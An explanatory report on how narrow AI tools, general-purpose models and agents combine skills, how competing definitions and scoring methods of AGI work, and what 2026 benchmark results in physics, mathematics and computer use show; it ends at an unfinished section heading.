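# Narrow AI tools and general capability: what current systems can do alone and what people must still combine

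## Background: narrow tools, general-purpose models and three kinds of composition

A narrow tool is a program or model built for one kind of task. A pocket calculator carries out fixed procedures for arithmetic. A chess engine searches the sequences of moves that could follow from a position, scores the positions they end in and returns the move that leads to the best one. A protein-structure predictor takes a protein's amino acid sequence and estimates the shape into which the chain folds. These programs do their one job faster or better than any person, but they can't do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter. General capability is competence across the range of tasks that people can do, including unfamiliar ones, although researchers define it in different ways. Current AI systems lie between the two. They have many skills, and much of their usefulness depends on composition, which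 means combining skills, tools or partial results to do something that none does alone.

The line between narrow and general-purpose AI is blurred. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's predictor of molecular structures, as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt models of this kind to related tasks, such as finding where small molecules bind to a protein. But those tasks all concern molecules, so for someone deciding what work to hand over, such a predictor is still a narrow tool.

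### Why a universal computer is not enough

One computer can run the calculator, the chess engine and the structure predictor, so in one sense the computer itself is general. A Turing machine is an abstract model of step-by-step calculation, and a universal Turing machine can imitate any other once it has a description of that machine. *Computing machinery and intelligence* (Turing, 1950) made the same point about digital computers. But universality does not supply the description, which for a digital computer is a program. Computers were universal for decades before anyone wrote a program that predicted protein shapes well.

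In machine learning, an algorithm finds the program in data instead of a person writing it, but the difficulty remains. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler observed that even an ideal, fully general learning algorithm "would enable but not entail" the learning of any particular skill, because time, information and computing power are limited.

Two theorems set harder limits. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. No program can do this for every case. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that used the first to predict whether it would itself stop, and then did the opposite. People and programs can still settle many individual cases easily. The no-free-lunch theorem concerns learning. Averaged over all possible problems, no learning algorithm beats any other, so an algorithm does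 well only if it suits the kind of problem it is given. People have no known way around either result, and Turing argued that mathematical limits on machines do not prove people superior. "Unbounded" capability is therefore the wrong standard for an AI system, since no person meets it.

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports a December 2025 exchange between LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, called human generality "simply an illusion". He argued that people play chess badly because they cannot hold enough of the tree of moves in memory. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but said that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines and could learn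 anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

Hassabis has the stronger argument about terminology. People are plainly broader than what Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) calls "machine savants like calculators", even if they play chess imperfectly. But the condition "given enough time, memory and data" is a large concession. An employer with a deadline is short of all three, so knowing what a system could learn in principle is little help in predicting what it can finish on time.

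### From model to agent

A general-purpose language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers make one. In pre-training, developers run huge amounts of text, and often images and sound, through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors, typically in predicting the next piece of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples, reward outputs that people prefer, and, for mathematics and code, reward answers that a program can verify. That last method needs a quick test of success, which is one reason to expect models to be better at checkable tasks than at open-ended ones. Many recent models also produce a "chain of thought",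 a series of steps that breaks a problem into smaller ones before the model answers. Producing these steps takes extra computing each time someone uses the model.

A general-purpose model uses the same weights for translation, summaries, medical questions and programming, so nobody has to write a separate program for each. A request in ordinary words specifies the task, much as a program does on a universal computer. But a computer executes its program exactly, while the quality of a model's response is limited by what the model learned in training.

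A model alone turns inputs into outputs. It can write a database query but cannot run it. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions. An agent is a model that works in a loop within a scaffold, choosing actions, using tools and reading the results. Usage of the term varies, however. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI's stresses independence ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic's depends on whether the model directs its own process and use of tools. Buyers can therefore learn little from the label alone, because a product that one firm sells as an agent may be a fixed sequence of model calls by the other's definition.

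Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, sets the loop out formally. An agent has five parts: a policy (the language model), a memory, a set of tools, a set of verifiers, and an environment in which it acts. Suppose someone wants last year's sales of electric bicycles in Germany. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The scaffold collects an observation, here the request and a list of the files in the working folder.
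2. It retrieves whatever in memory bears on the request, perhaps a note that the client counts bicycles and not revenue.
3. The model proposes an action, such as a web search with certain terms.
4. A verifier checks that the call is well formed and that the agent has permission to make it.
5. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to memory, and the next turn begins.

Verification can depend on the stakes. In Xu's account, a read-only query may go through with little checking, while a payment or a change to a live system needs more evidence or a person's approval. So a person can still be involved even when the model chooses every step. The tools in step 5 are often narrow. For example, an agent that needs to do long division correctly can call a calculator.

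### Three kinds of composition

For example, a bicycle maker might need a market report to decide whether to enter the German market. The work has five stages, and each stage after the first uses the results of earlier ones.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | A narrow tool for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find data | The client's question | Sales tables and articles, with sources | Search engine |
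| Clean it | Raw tables | One table with consistent units and no duplicates | Data-cleaning script |
| Analyse it | The clean table | Growth rates, market shares, a forecast | Statistics package |
| Chart it | The results | Figures | Charting program |
| Write it up | Results and figures | Text with a recommendation | Word processor, for the layout only |

Suppose one source counts the bicycles that factories ship to shops, and another counts the bicycles that shops sell to riders. If both counts enter the table as "sales", the script, statistics and charts can all work perfectly and the recommendation will still be wrong. Somebody or something has to notice that the counts measure different things and that the client cares about sales to riders. Where in the process this happens depends on who combines the parts.

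Composition can take place **inside one model**. Given a short table and a request for a paragraph of advice, a language model may combine arithmetic, knowledge of the bicycle trade and plain writing in a single response. Some networks are literally divided into parts that do different work. Drexler cites a 2017 translation system in which a managing component passed fragments of each sentence to a few small networks chosen from thousands. During training, these "experts" came to specialise in different features of grammar and meaning, though nobody had assigned the specialities. The drawback, as Drexler put it, is that a black box that performs a complex task reproduces the structure of the task inside the box and hides it. A reader who doubts the bicycle forecast therefore has no intermediate table to inspect.

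**An agent** can also join tools by calling them and carrying results from stage to stage. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a financial report made this way. An orchestrating agent sends one agent to search for news and company filings, a second to extract revenue and income from the filings, and a third to run code on the figures, then assembles the summary itself. None of the four could produce the report alone. The intermediate results exist as files, which a person can check. An error in one file passes to the next unless something catches it, so the success rate of the whole chain can differ from that of each stage.

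The oldest arrangement is composition **by a person**. An analyst searches, runs the script, looks at the chart, sees an odd jump in March and goes back to the source. The tools produce partial results, and the analyst plans the work and decides what to check. If a firm reports that "AI wrote" its market study but an employee did this part, the study is evidence of what the employee and the tools can do together.

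*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives a small economic model of how much combining different skills can matter. Each worker has a coding score, *a*, and a writing score, *b*. Competence is their harmonic mean, 2/(1/*a* + 1/*b*), so a low score on either skill reduces it sharply. A coder with scores of 9 and 1 has a competence of 1.8, as does a writer with 1 and 9. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 on each skill and has a competence of 5. The model also includes coordinators, who score 1 on both skills and would come last in any individual test. Adding one to each of two six-person teams raises their total output from about 165 to 182, because coordination affects how well everybody else's work combines. The numbers are invented and don't measure real firms, but the example shows why ranking people by individual test scores can miss the most useful member of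 a team.

The model also suggests a difficulty for AI teams, because copies of one AI model share the same gaps and can't cover for one another as people with different strengths can. If ten copies all overlook the difference between shipments and retail sales, using ten is no safer than using one. Different tools and scaffolds reduce the overlap because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, a scaffold built for one field tends to turn a general model into a specialist.

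### The dispute over services and agents

Before language models could do a wide range of tasks, writers on AI disagreed about what form general capability would take. Drexler expected it to come from a collection of narrow services. He argued that human organisations already do what no individual can by dividing knowledge and labour, and that there is little to gain from merging day-to-day work in, say, organic chemistry and financial management. He pictured all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile covering part of it. A matching system would represent tasks and services as lists of numbers and send each task to the nearest suitable service. If no service covered a task, another service that develops new services would create one. The collection as a whole would have general intelligence, even though no single agent in it did.

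In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued against a related proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who wanted advanced AI to work like Google Maps. Google Maps calculates and displays the best route, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent would calculate the route and then drive it. In this debate, a "tool" is a system that leaves action to people, however wide its range of tasks, so a narrow program that trades shares by itself counts as an agent.

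Gwern's economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, under which the slowest step limits the gain from speeding up the others. If a person's approval takes half the time of a decision, no improvement in the machine can make the whole process more than twice as fast. The owner therefore gains more by removing the person as the machine improves. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of engines. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that the engine suggested, and still contributed a good deal. From around 2007, wins came increasingly from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, and people's contribution shrank largely to preparing openings.

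Another argument is that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and which outside sources to consult will learn and infer better than one that cannot. An agent can always decline to act, so it should never do worse than a tool, though Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when declining is best.

Neither forecast closely matches what happened. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that specialised systems had been expected to provide specialised services, but one general technology now provides many of them. Drexler also granted that general agents might be easier to achieve than the 2019 report had supposed, but still saw no persuasive case that a single powerful agent is more valuable than an organised set of task-focused ones. Gwern was right about the pull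 towards agents, but Gwern's claim about intelligence looks weaker because language models acquired broad knowledge from stored text before they acted on anything, as Drexler also notes. Chess is also a favourable case for removing people because every game ends with an undisputed result, while a market report has no comparable test of success. Gwern allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow the change.

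Developers now combine both by building agents in which a general model calls narrow tools. Tomašev and colleagues defend an updated version of Drexler's view, in which general capability first appears as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, mainly because a business will not pay for the strongest model where a cheaper specialist is good enough. They allow that people may fill gaps in the patchwork, and count the result as a weaker form of general AI so long as the agents set the objectives and do the coordinating. The open question in all these accounts is coordination. Drexler treated it as one more service that developers would learn to supply. In October 2026, Imas and colleagues judged current AI "still fairly poor" at it.

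In December 2026 the strongest models open to the public are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. People still ask them single questions, but much of the demanding work goes to agents built on them, which write and test software or pursue research problems, alone or in large teams. Imas and colleagues describe thousands of agents working in parallel on open problems in mathematics. OpenAI researchers found it hard to make such agents cooperate, because in training they easily settled into working separately instead of dividing the labour. In the wider labour market, Imas and colleagues see leaner start-ups, while employers want experienced managers at least as much as before, because complicated projects shared by several teams need someone to steer them.

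## Decide what would count as general capability

A system with general capability is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and how far current AI is from it depends on the definition. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said he believed the company had reached AGI. Two months later Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes about AI, judged a newer model from a rival firm to be "almost" there. Much of the disagreement is about definitions, which differ on which tasks count, whom the system has to match, and whether to measure what it can already do or how readily it learns.

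### Skill, breadth and learning

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can buy as much of it as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. A chess engine plays superbly and cannot learn draughts. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. At the centre of the formal measure is a ratio, worked out for each task and then averaged over a range of tasks:

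generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Chollet's measure of intelligence divides how far a task departs from what the system has encountered before by what the system started with plus the practice it needed. Suppose two systems with the same starting knowledge learn to write equally good market reports in a firm's house format, one from five old reports and the other from five thousand. The first is far more intelligent by this measure.

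Nobody can compute the ratio exactly for a real model, because its terms depend on the lengths of the shortest programs for a task, and no general procedure finds those. Researchers instead test systems on puzzles that are new to them. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the ARC-AGI puzzles as a measure of "few-shot generalization on novel tasks", meaning the ability to work out a new rule from a handful of examples.

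*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, goes back to measuring skill but separates how well a system performs from the range of tasks it can handle. It sorts systems into a grid with columns for narrow and general systems and rows for levels of performance, which are mostly set by comparison with adults who have the relevant skill.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example in 2023 | General example in 2023 |
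|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Voice assistants | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue at chess | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, current chess engines | None |

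To count as general, a system must reach a given level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A system can therefore be "competent" overall and superhuman at a few tasks. Superhuman performance at a narrow task does not move a tool closer to the grid's general column, so AlphaFold would stay in the narrow column however much it improved at its task.

Two columns are a coarse measure of breadth. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, 2025) uses five degrees of generality, from a system that does a single task to one that does the full range of tasks people do. It rates generality separately from autonomy, efficacy and the complexity of the system's goals. A broad model that only answers questions therefore gets a different profile from a narrow program that trades shares unsupervised, and a regulator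 might worry more about the trading program.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defined general capability as matching most human experts on most of the intellectual work people do at a computer. This definition leaves out physical work and dealing with people. As Mollick points out, it also leaves out most actual jobs, because computer work is only one part of them. It is roughly the "competent" level of the 2023 grid, limited to computer work. After trials of Claude Fable 5.2 on hard tasks in several fields, Mollick called the model "Jagged AGI", meaning that it is far better at some tasks than at others that people find no harder. Mollick thinks the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they no longer come from simple errors or invented facts.

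That definition uses the word "most" twice, so a system could fail at a third of computer tasks and still qualify. The label would be useless to a firm whose work falls in that third, so some researchers prefer to list the abilities one by one.

### A score built from human tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed list of abilities that would count as general capability. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and takes its list from psychometrics, the study of mental testing. Over more than a century, psychologists gave people many kinds of test and used a statistical method called factor analysis to find which scores rise and fall together. The main theory from this work, Cattell-Horn-Carroll, divides general intelligence into broad abilities and those into narrower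 ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities for AI and gave each a tenth of the total score. A system earns points by doing the kinds of tasks that psychologists set for people.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
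| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a draft seen yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and invent no facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
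| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read, calculate and react quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total out of 100** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new experience. It scored 4 out of 10 for retrieval, with four of the six points for producing ideas and words fluently and none of the four for avoiding invented facts.

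These scores date from 2025 and don't directly measure the systems on sale now. The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still shows only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone can estimate a newer model's score, because the framework is a list of tasks that people grade by hand, not a fixed set of questions. This protects against developers training on the test, but two graders may score the same model differently.

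Users of commercial systems can work around some of the low scores by pasting months of notes into a model's context window, the text it can take in at one time, or by connecting the model to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they give a brittle illusion of generality. They also say that long contexts are expensive and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. This objection is a good one if the question is whether the model has a mind like an adult's, but an employer has less reason to care. An accountant who relies on a filing cabinet is still competent, and so is an agent whose notes are good enough for the job. Finding out whether they are requires testing the model together with its notes and tools.

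The ten abilities come from psychology, where they describe how people differ from one another, and models' abilities may not divide up the same way. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study found a single general factor behind language models' scores, while another found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. A score of 100 represents someone who has mastered every ability on the list, which is more than most educated adults could manage. The score measures human-level cognition, not wages or output, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it doesn't directly predict automation.

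### Three averages of the same ten scores

The total of 57 is an arithmetic mean, and other averages of the same scores give very different results. As shares of the maximum, GPT-5's scores are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3.

- The **arithmetic mean** is their sum divided by ten: 5.7 ÷ 10 = 0.57, or 57%.
- The **geometric mean** is the tenth root of their product. One of the scores is zero, so the product is zero and so is the mean.
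- The **minimum** is the lowest score, also zero.

With the arithmetic mean, strength in one ability fully makes up for weakness in another. A system that loses ten points on memory and gains ten on mathematics keeps the same average. This is reasonable for a person who sends a model separate questions and picks the ones it is good at. With the minimum, strength in one ability never makes up for weakness in another. This fits a job that needs every ability at once, where the weakest sets the limit. The geometric mean lies between the two. Doubling one score cancels out halving another, but a zero in any ability makes the overall score zero.

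Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean because it lets skill at algebra make up for an inability to remember anything new, and a system with that gap is not general. Fourati instead uses the power mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*. Lowering *p* reduces how much a strong ability can make up for a weak one. To calculate the power mean, one raises each score to the power *p*, takes the arithmetic mean of the results, and raises that to the power 1/*p*. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, letting it approach 0 gives the geometric mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean, which Imas and colleagues use for workers who need both coding and writing.

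Fourati averages the score over all values of the exponent *p* from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one. GPT-5 scores 58% when *p* is 1 (Fourati starts from a total one point higher), 50% at 0.5, 16% at 0 and almost 0 below −0.5. Its average over the whole range is 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4.

The geometric mean of 16% looks odd, since the calculation above gave zero. The difference is a floor. Before averaging, Fourati replaces any score of zero with one millionth, so that a single failure does not wipe out everything else. The choice of floor has a large effect, as does the one low score, which one can check by repeating the calculation on the ten scores in the table:

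| Average | As scored | Storage left out | Storage raised to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 63% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 15% with the floor, 0% without | 58% | 54% |
| Minimum | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Coherence-based measure | 23% | 58% | 54% |

Almost all of the difference between 57% and 23% comes from long-term memory storage. GPT-5's other nine scores are uneven, but not enough for the averaging method to matter much. If the storage score rose to 30%, the arithmetic mean would gain three points and the coherence-based measure would gain 31. Raising the floor from one millionth to 1% would lift the coherence-based score from 23% to about 36% with no change in the model, though lowering it further would make little difference. The 24% score is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 lacked something essential, but it is a poor estimate of how much remained to be done.

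The same choice comes up within each ability. GPT-5 scores 7 out of 10 for reasoning, with full marks for deduction and none for adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback. Fourati recalculates the reasoning score with a weighted geometric mean and gets 19% instead of 70%. Any person or model will score zero on something if abilities are split finely enough, and a strict average will then indicate near-total incompetence. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the basic criticism. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero for storage, which would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten ability scores with the total. For most purposes, the ten scores are more useful than the total.

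### Claims that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Brockman told reporters that people might later see it as the arrival of AGI and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Accounts of the company's position differ. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that the company said Astra probably marks the onset of AGI, but Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, writes that it was not officially calling the model AGI.

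OpenAI's charter, which Franzen quotes, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This standard is demanding because economically valuable work includes nursing, building and driving, which a model confined to a computer cannot do. Even for desk work, OpenAI would need evidence that the system does whole jobs better than the people now paid to do them. In the launch demonstrations Fried described, Astra formatted a contract, laid out a circuit board and drafted a tax return from a wage statement. These single tasks make Astra look broad and capable, but they fall far short of the charter's standard.

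Brockman did not rely on the charter either when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, which had been part of an agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that the two companies once treated AGI as an AI able to earn $100 billion in profit. They reject that measure because a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

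Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, also said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) objects that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition, a test or a threshold. The objection is fair, and without a definition nobody can prove or refute the claim.

The best evidence for Astra's general capability concerns learning, which is Chollet's criterion. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels in the benchmark's unfamiliar games. It scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the benchmark's organizers did not treat even the higher score as proof of AGI. Learning efficiently in small games with definite rules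 is an advance by one definition, but it doesn't show whether Astra can learn a firm's unwritten rules as efficiently.

A narrower claim can be more informative. The newsletter Latent Space had early access to Astra and ran more than 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) through it on practical jobs. Its writers said they weren't qualified to judge whether the model was AGI, but they called it a fully capable AI engineer, able to label data, train other models, read the logs and fix what had gone wrong. An employer can check that claim against the work of a junior engineer, but has no comparable way to check a claim about an "era".

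### Whether the distance has a size

Even if everyone agreed on a definition of general capability, it might still be impossible to say how far a system was from meeting it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units. Each degree Celsius on a thermometer is the same increase in temperature, so one rise can be twice as large as another. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but the scores don't show that this pupil is 50% better. Gaps in AI benchmark scores can't be converted into gaps in ability either, because the scores are not exactly proportional to what the benchmarks test, and what they test is not practically identical to the ability we care about.

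More elaborate measures have the same problem. The research group Epoch AI combines about 50 benchmarks into a single index, using an S-shaped curve to convert percentages into units of capability. On a typical benchmark, a model that scores 50% is one unit above a model that scores 27%, and a model that scores 88% is two units above the one that scores 50%. But a different curve fits the data about equally well and would give different intervals. Time horizons, which measure the length of task that a model completes half the time, have a natural unit in minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. Lewis points out that if minutes were also units of capability, the step between these two versions would be larger than all the progress in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5.

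That last argument does not refute anyone who treats the horizon as only a length of time, and Lewis allows that time might be the right unit. The general point still holds, however, and one can test it on the psychometric scores. If the last few points in each ability are much harder to earn than the first, so that true proficiency is the square of the score, GPT-5's average falls from 57% to 42%. If the first points are harder and proficiency is the square root of the score, the average rises to 70%, and the test results don't show which assumption is right.

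GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so neither stretching the scales nor changing the weights can put GPT-4 ahead. Lewis accepts that such rankings are usually sound, and that people can sometimes rank the sizes of the gaps as well. For example, the United States is clearly further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is, even though democracy has no unit. A related essay, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, offers some hope that the steps on the way to AGI will, by luck, be ones that people would weight equally anyway, but nobody has shown that they are.

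Fourati's attempt to validate the coherence-based measure has the same problem. Fourati supports the measure by noting that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of roughly 10% to 18%, depending on the model version, on an earlier set of ARC puzzles. This is weak evidence because the two tests have different questions and their percentages have no common unit.

Lewis's argument also has less force against yes-or-no questions, such as whether a system meets a stated threshold, because answering them requires no units. A firm can decide to stop reviewing a type of report once fewer than one in a hundred contains a serious error, and then count errors. It can also measure the remaining gap in units relevant to the decision, such as hours of correction per report. How much of a particular job a person must still do therefore has a numerical answer, even though the broader question of how far AI is from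 general capability may have no single one. Lewis similarly recommends breaking broad questions into specific ones and arguing about each in its own terms.

### Which definition to use

The definition should follow from the decision, and whoever makes the decision should settle on it before looking at any scores.

| Decision | Suitable definition | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over one recurring task | None; general capability is irrelevant | Error rate and cost on that task |
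| Buy one system for varied desk work | Mollick's, with the firm's own list of tasks in place of "most" | Results beside those of the firm's own experts |
| Use a system on work that keeps changing | Chollet's efficiency in learning | Examples and corrections needed before it does a new task well |
| Leave a system alone on a long project | The minimum, over the abilities that the project needs | The weakest of those abilities, with tools and scaffold in place |
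| Find out what a model lacks | The ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues | The separate scores; the total only as a summary |
| Set rules for a class of systems | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's degrees of generality, together with autonomy | The range of tasks, and what the system may do without approval |
| Forecast effects on employment | The economic standard in OpenAI's charter | Whole jobs, including their physical and social parts |
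| Write a contract that depends on "AGI" | A named test with a threshold and a judge | Whether both parties would accept the result if they lost |

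## Test single tasks that have checkable answers

A firm that wants to hand over one recurring task needs to know how often the system gets it wrong and what each attempt costs. If the task has a checkable answer, the firm can measure both directly:

1. Collect a few dozen real examples, and write down exactly what the model will receive with each one.
2. Choose the model, the scaffold and the tools, and decide whether the model may search the web.
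3. Set a limit on time, money or steps, the same for every system under test.
4. Decide what counts as a right answer before anyone sees the results.
5. Run every example several times, each time in a fresh session.
6. Give some of the same examples to skilled people with the same tools, and record their time and errors.

Even careful published tests skip some of these steps, usually the repeated runs, because running agents on hard problems is expensive.

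### Physics calculations

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 research problems from specialists for *TheoPhysEval*. They asked for problems whose answers were easy to check, hard to guess and not available anywhere. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their own recent papers and changed some of its parameters, which is also how supervisors find exercises for new graduate students.

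One problem is to find the width of the first streaks in a fluid flowing over a flat plate, at a height of 1% of the plate's length. The prompt gives the Reynolds number (the ratio of the flow's inertia to its friction). The solver has to simulate the flow in three dimensions by solving the equations of fluid motion numerically, then measure the streaks. The answer is a single number, so a program can mark it.

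Chandra and colleagues estimate that a leading specialist would need about a day or less for a typical problem. Each agent had a small virtual machine and eight hours for most problems. Each agent tried every problem once with web search and once without.

| Agent's model | Right out of 50, with web search | Right out of 50, without | Cost per problem with web search, at list prices |
|---|---|---|---|
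| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 |

*Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* reported in February 2025 that the best models at the time left most of its research-level problems unsolved. With web search, Astra failed only one problem, which gives a curve and asks for the differential equation behind it. No other agent solved it either. Weaker agents made errors that a specialist would notice. For example, on a problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, Gemini and GLM used formulas from a paper on the five-dimensional case without adapting them.

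Each agent was run only once, so small differences in the table mean little. A score of 49 out of 50 is consistent with a true success rate of about 90% or higher. The small effect of web search is more informative, because many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. That literature doesn't include a firm's internal methods, so a test of work that depends on those methods has to supply the documents that describe them.

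### Mathematics problems

FrontierMath is a set of original problems by professional mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can run Python code and use up to a million tokens, and it submits a short program that returns the answer. A correct answer earns one point, with no partial credit.

Most of the problems are secret, but a sample problem from the benchmark's launch in 2024, before Tier 4 existed, shows the style. The solver must find a polynomial *p* of degree 19 that meets several conditions, including that the curve *p*(*x*) = *p*(*y*) splits into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. The answer to report is *p*(19), a 25-digit number that is too long to guess. Code helps only once the solver recognises that a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial (a standard family) meets the conditions, and then a few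 lines are enough.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on Tier 4 as 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 secret problems. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists a perfect score for GPT-6.1 Sol in a run that Epoch AI began on 29 September 2026. A year earlier, GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of an older version of Tier 4.

OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to part of it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, in 2025 OpenAI had 28 of the 48 secret problems, with their solutions, while Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. Astra missed only one problem in total, so it must have solved nearly all of those that OpenAI had never seen, and access cannot explain its score. Still, the people who wrote these problems already knew the answers. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that Astra solved 3% of 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 for each.

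### Computer use

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 desktop computer jobs that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one job, the agent prepares a travel-expenses claim. It reads a guide to find the account codes, fills in an old web portal, matches receipts in an email account with charges on a bank statement, and finds the employee's details in a previous claim. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what the claim should include. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user before it submits anything. A marking program compares the final state of the computer with a list of checkpoints, which averages about 27 per job.

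The benchmark has two scores. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints that the agent meets, and the strict score is the share of jobs in which it meets all of them. Astra's reported 72.6% is a partial score, so it does not mean that Astra finished 73% of the jobs. OpenAI measured it on the jobs that work without internet access, and estimated the time at roughly 40 minutes per job by simulating delays. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes per job.

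OpenAI's announcement gives no strict score for Astra, but other systems have strict scores far below their partial scores. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* lists an agent from the company Simular with a partial score of 73.0% and a strict score of 28.25%. Claude Fable 5.1 has a partial score of 77.9% and a strict score of 41.7%, though Anthropic modified some of the tasks and the marking. The strict score is usually the relevant one for an employer, since a finance department will send back an expenses claim with only 20 of its 27 details right.

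In the June 2026 results, agents operated programs and wrote code well, but they forgot stated constraints, missed messages that arrived during the job, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

### Questions the model has already seen

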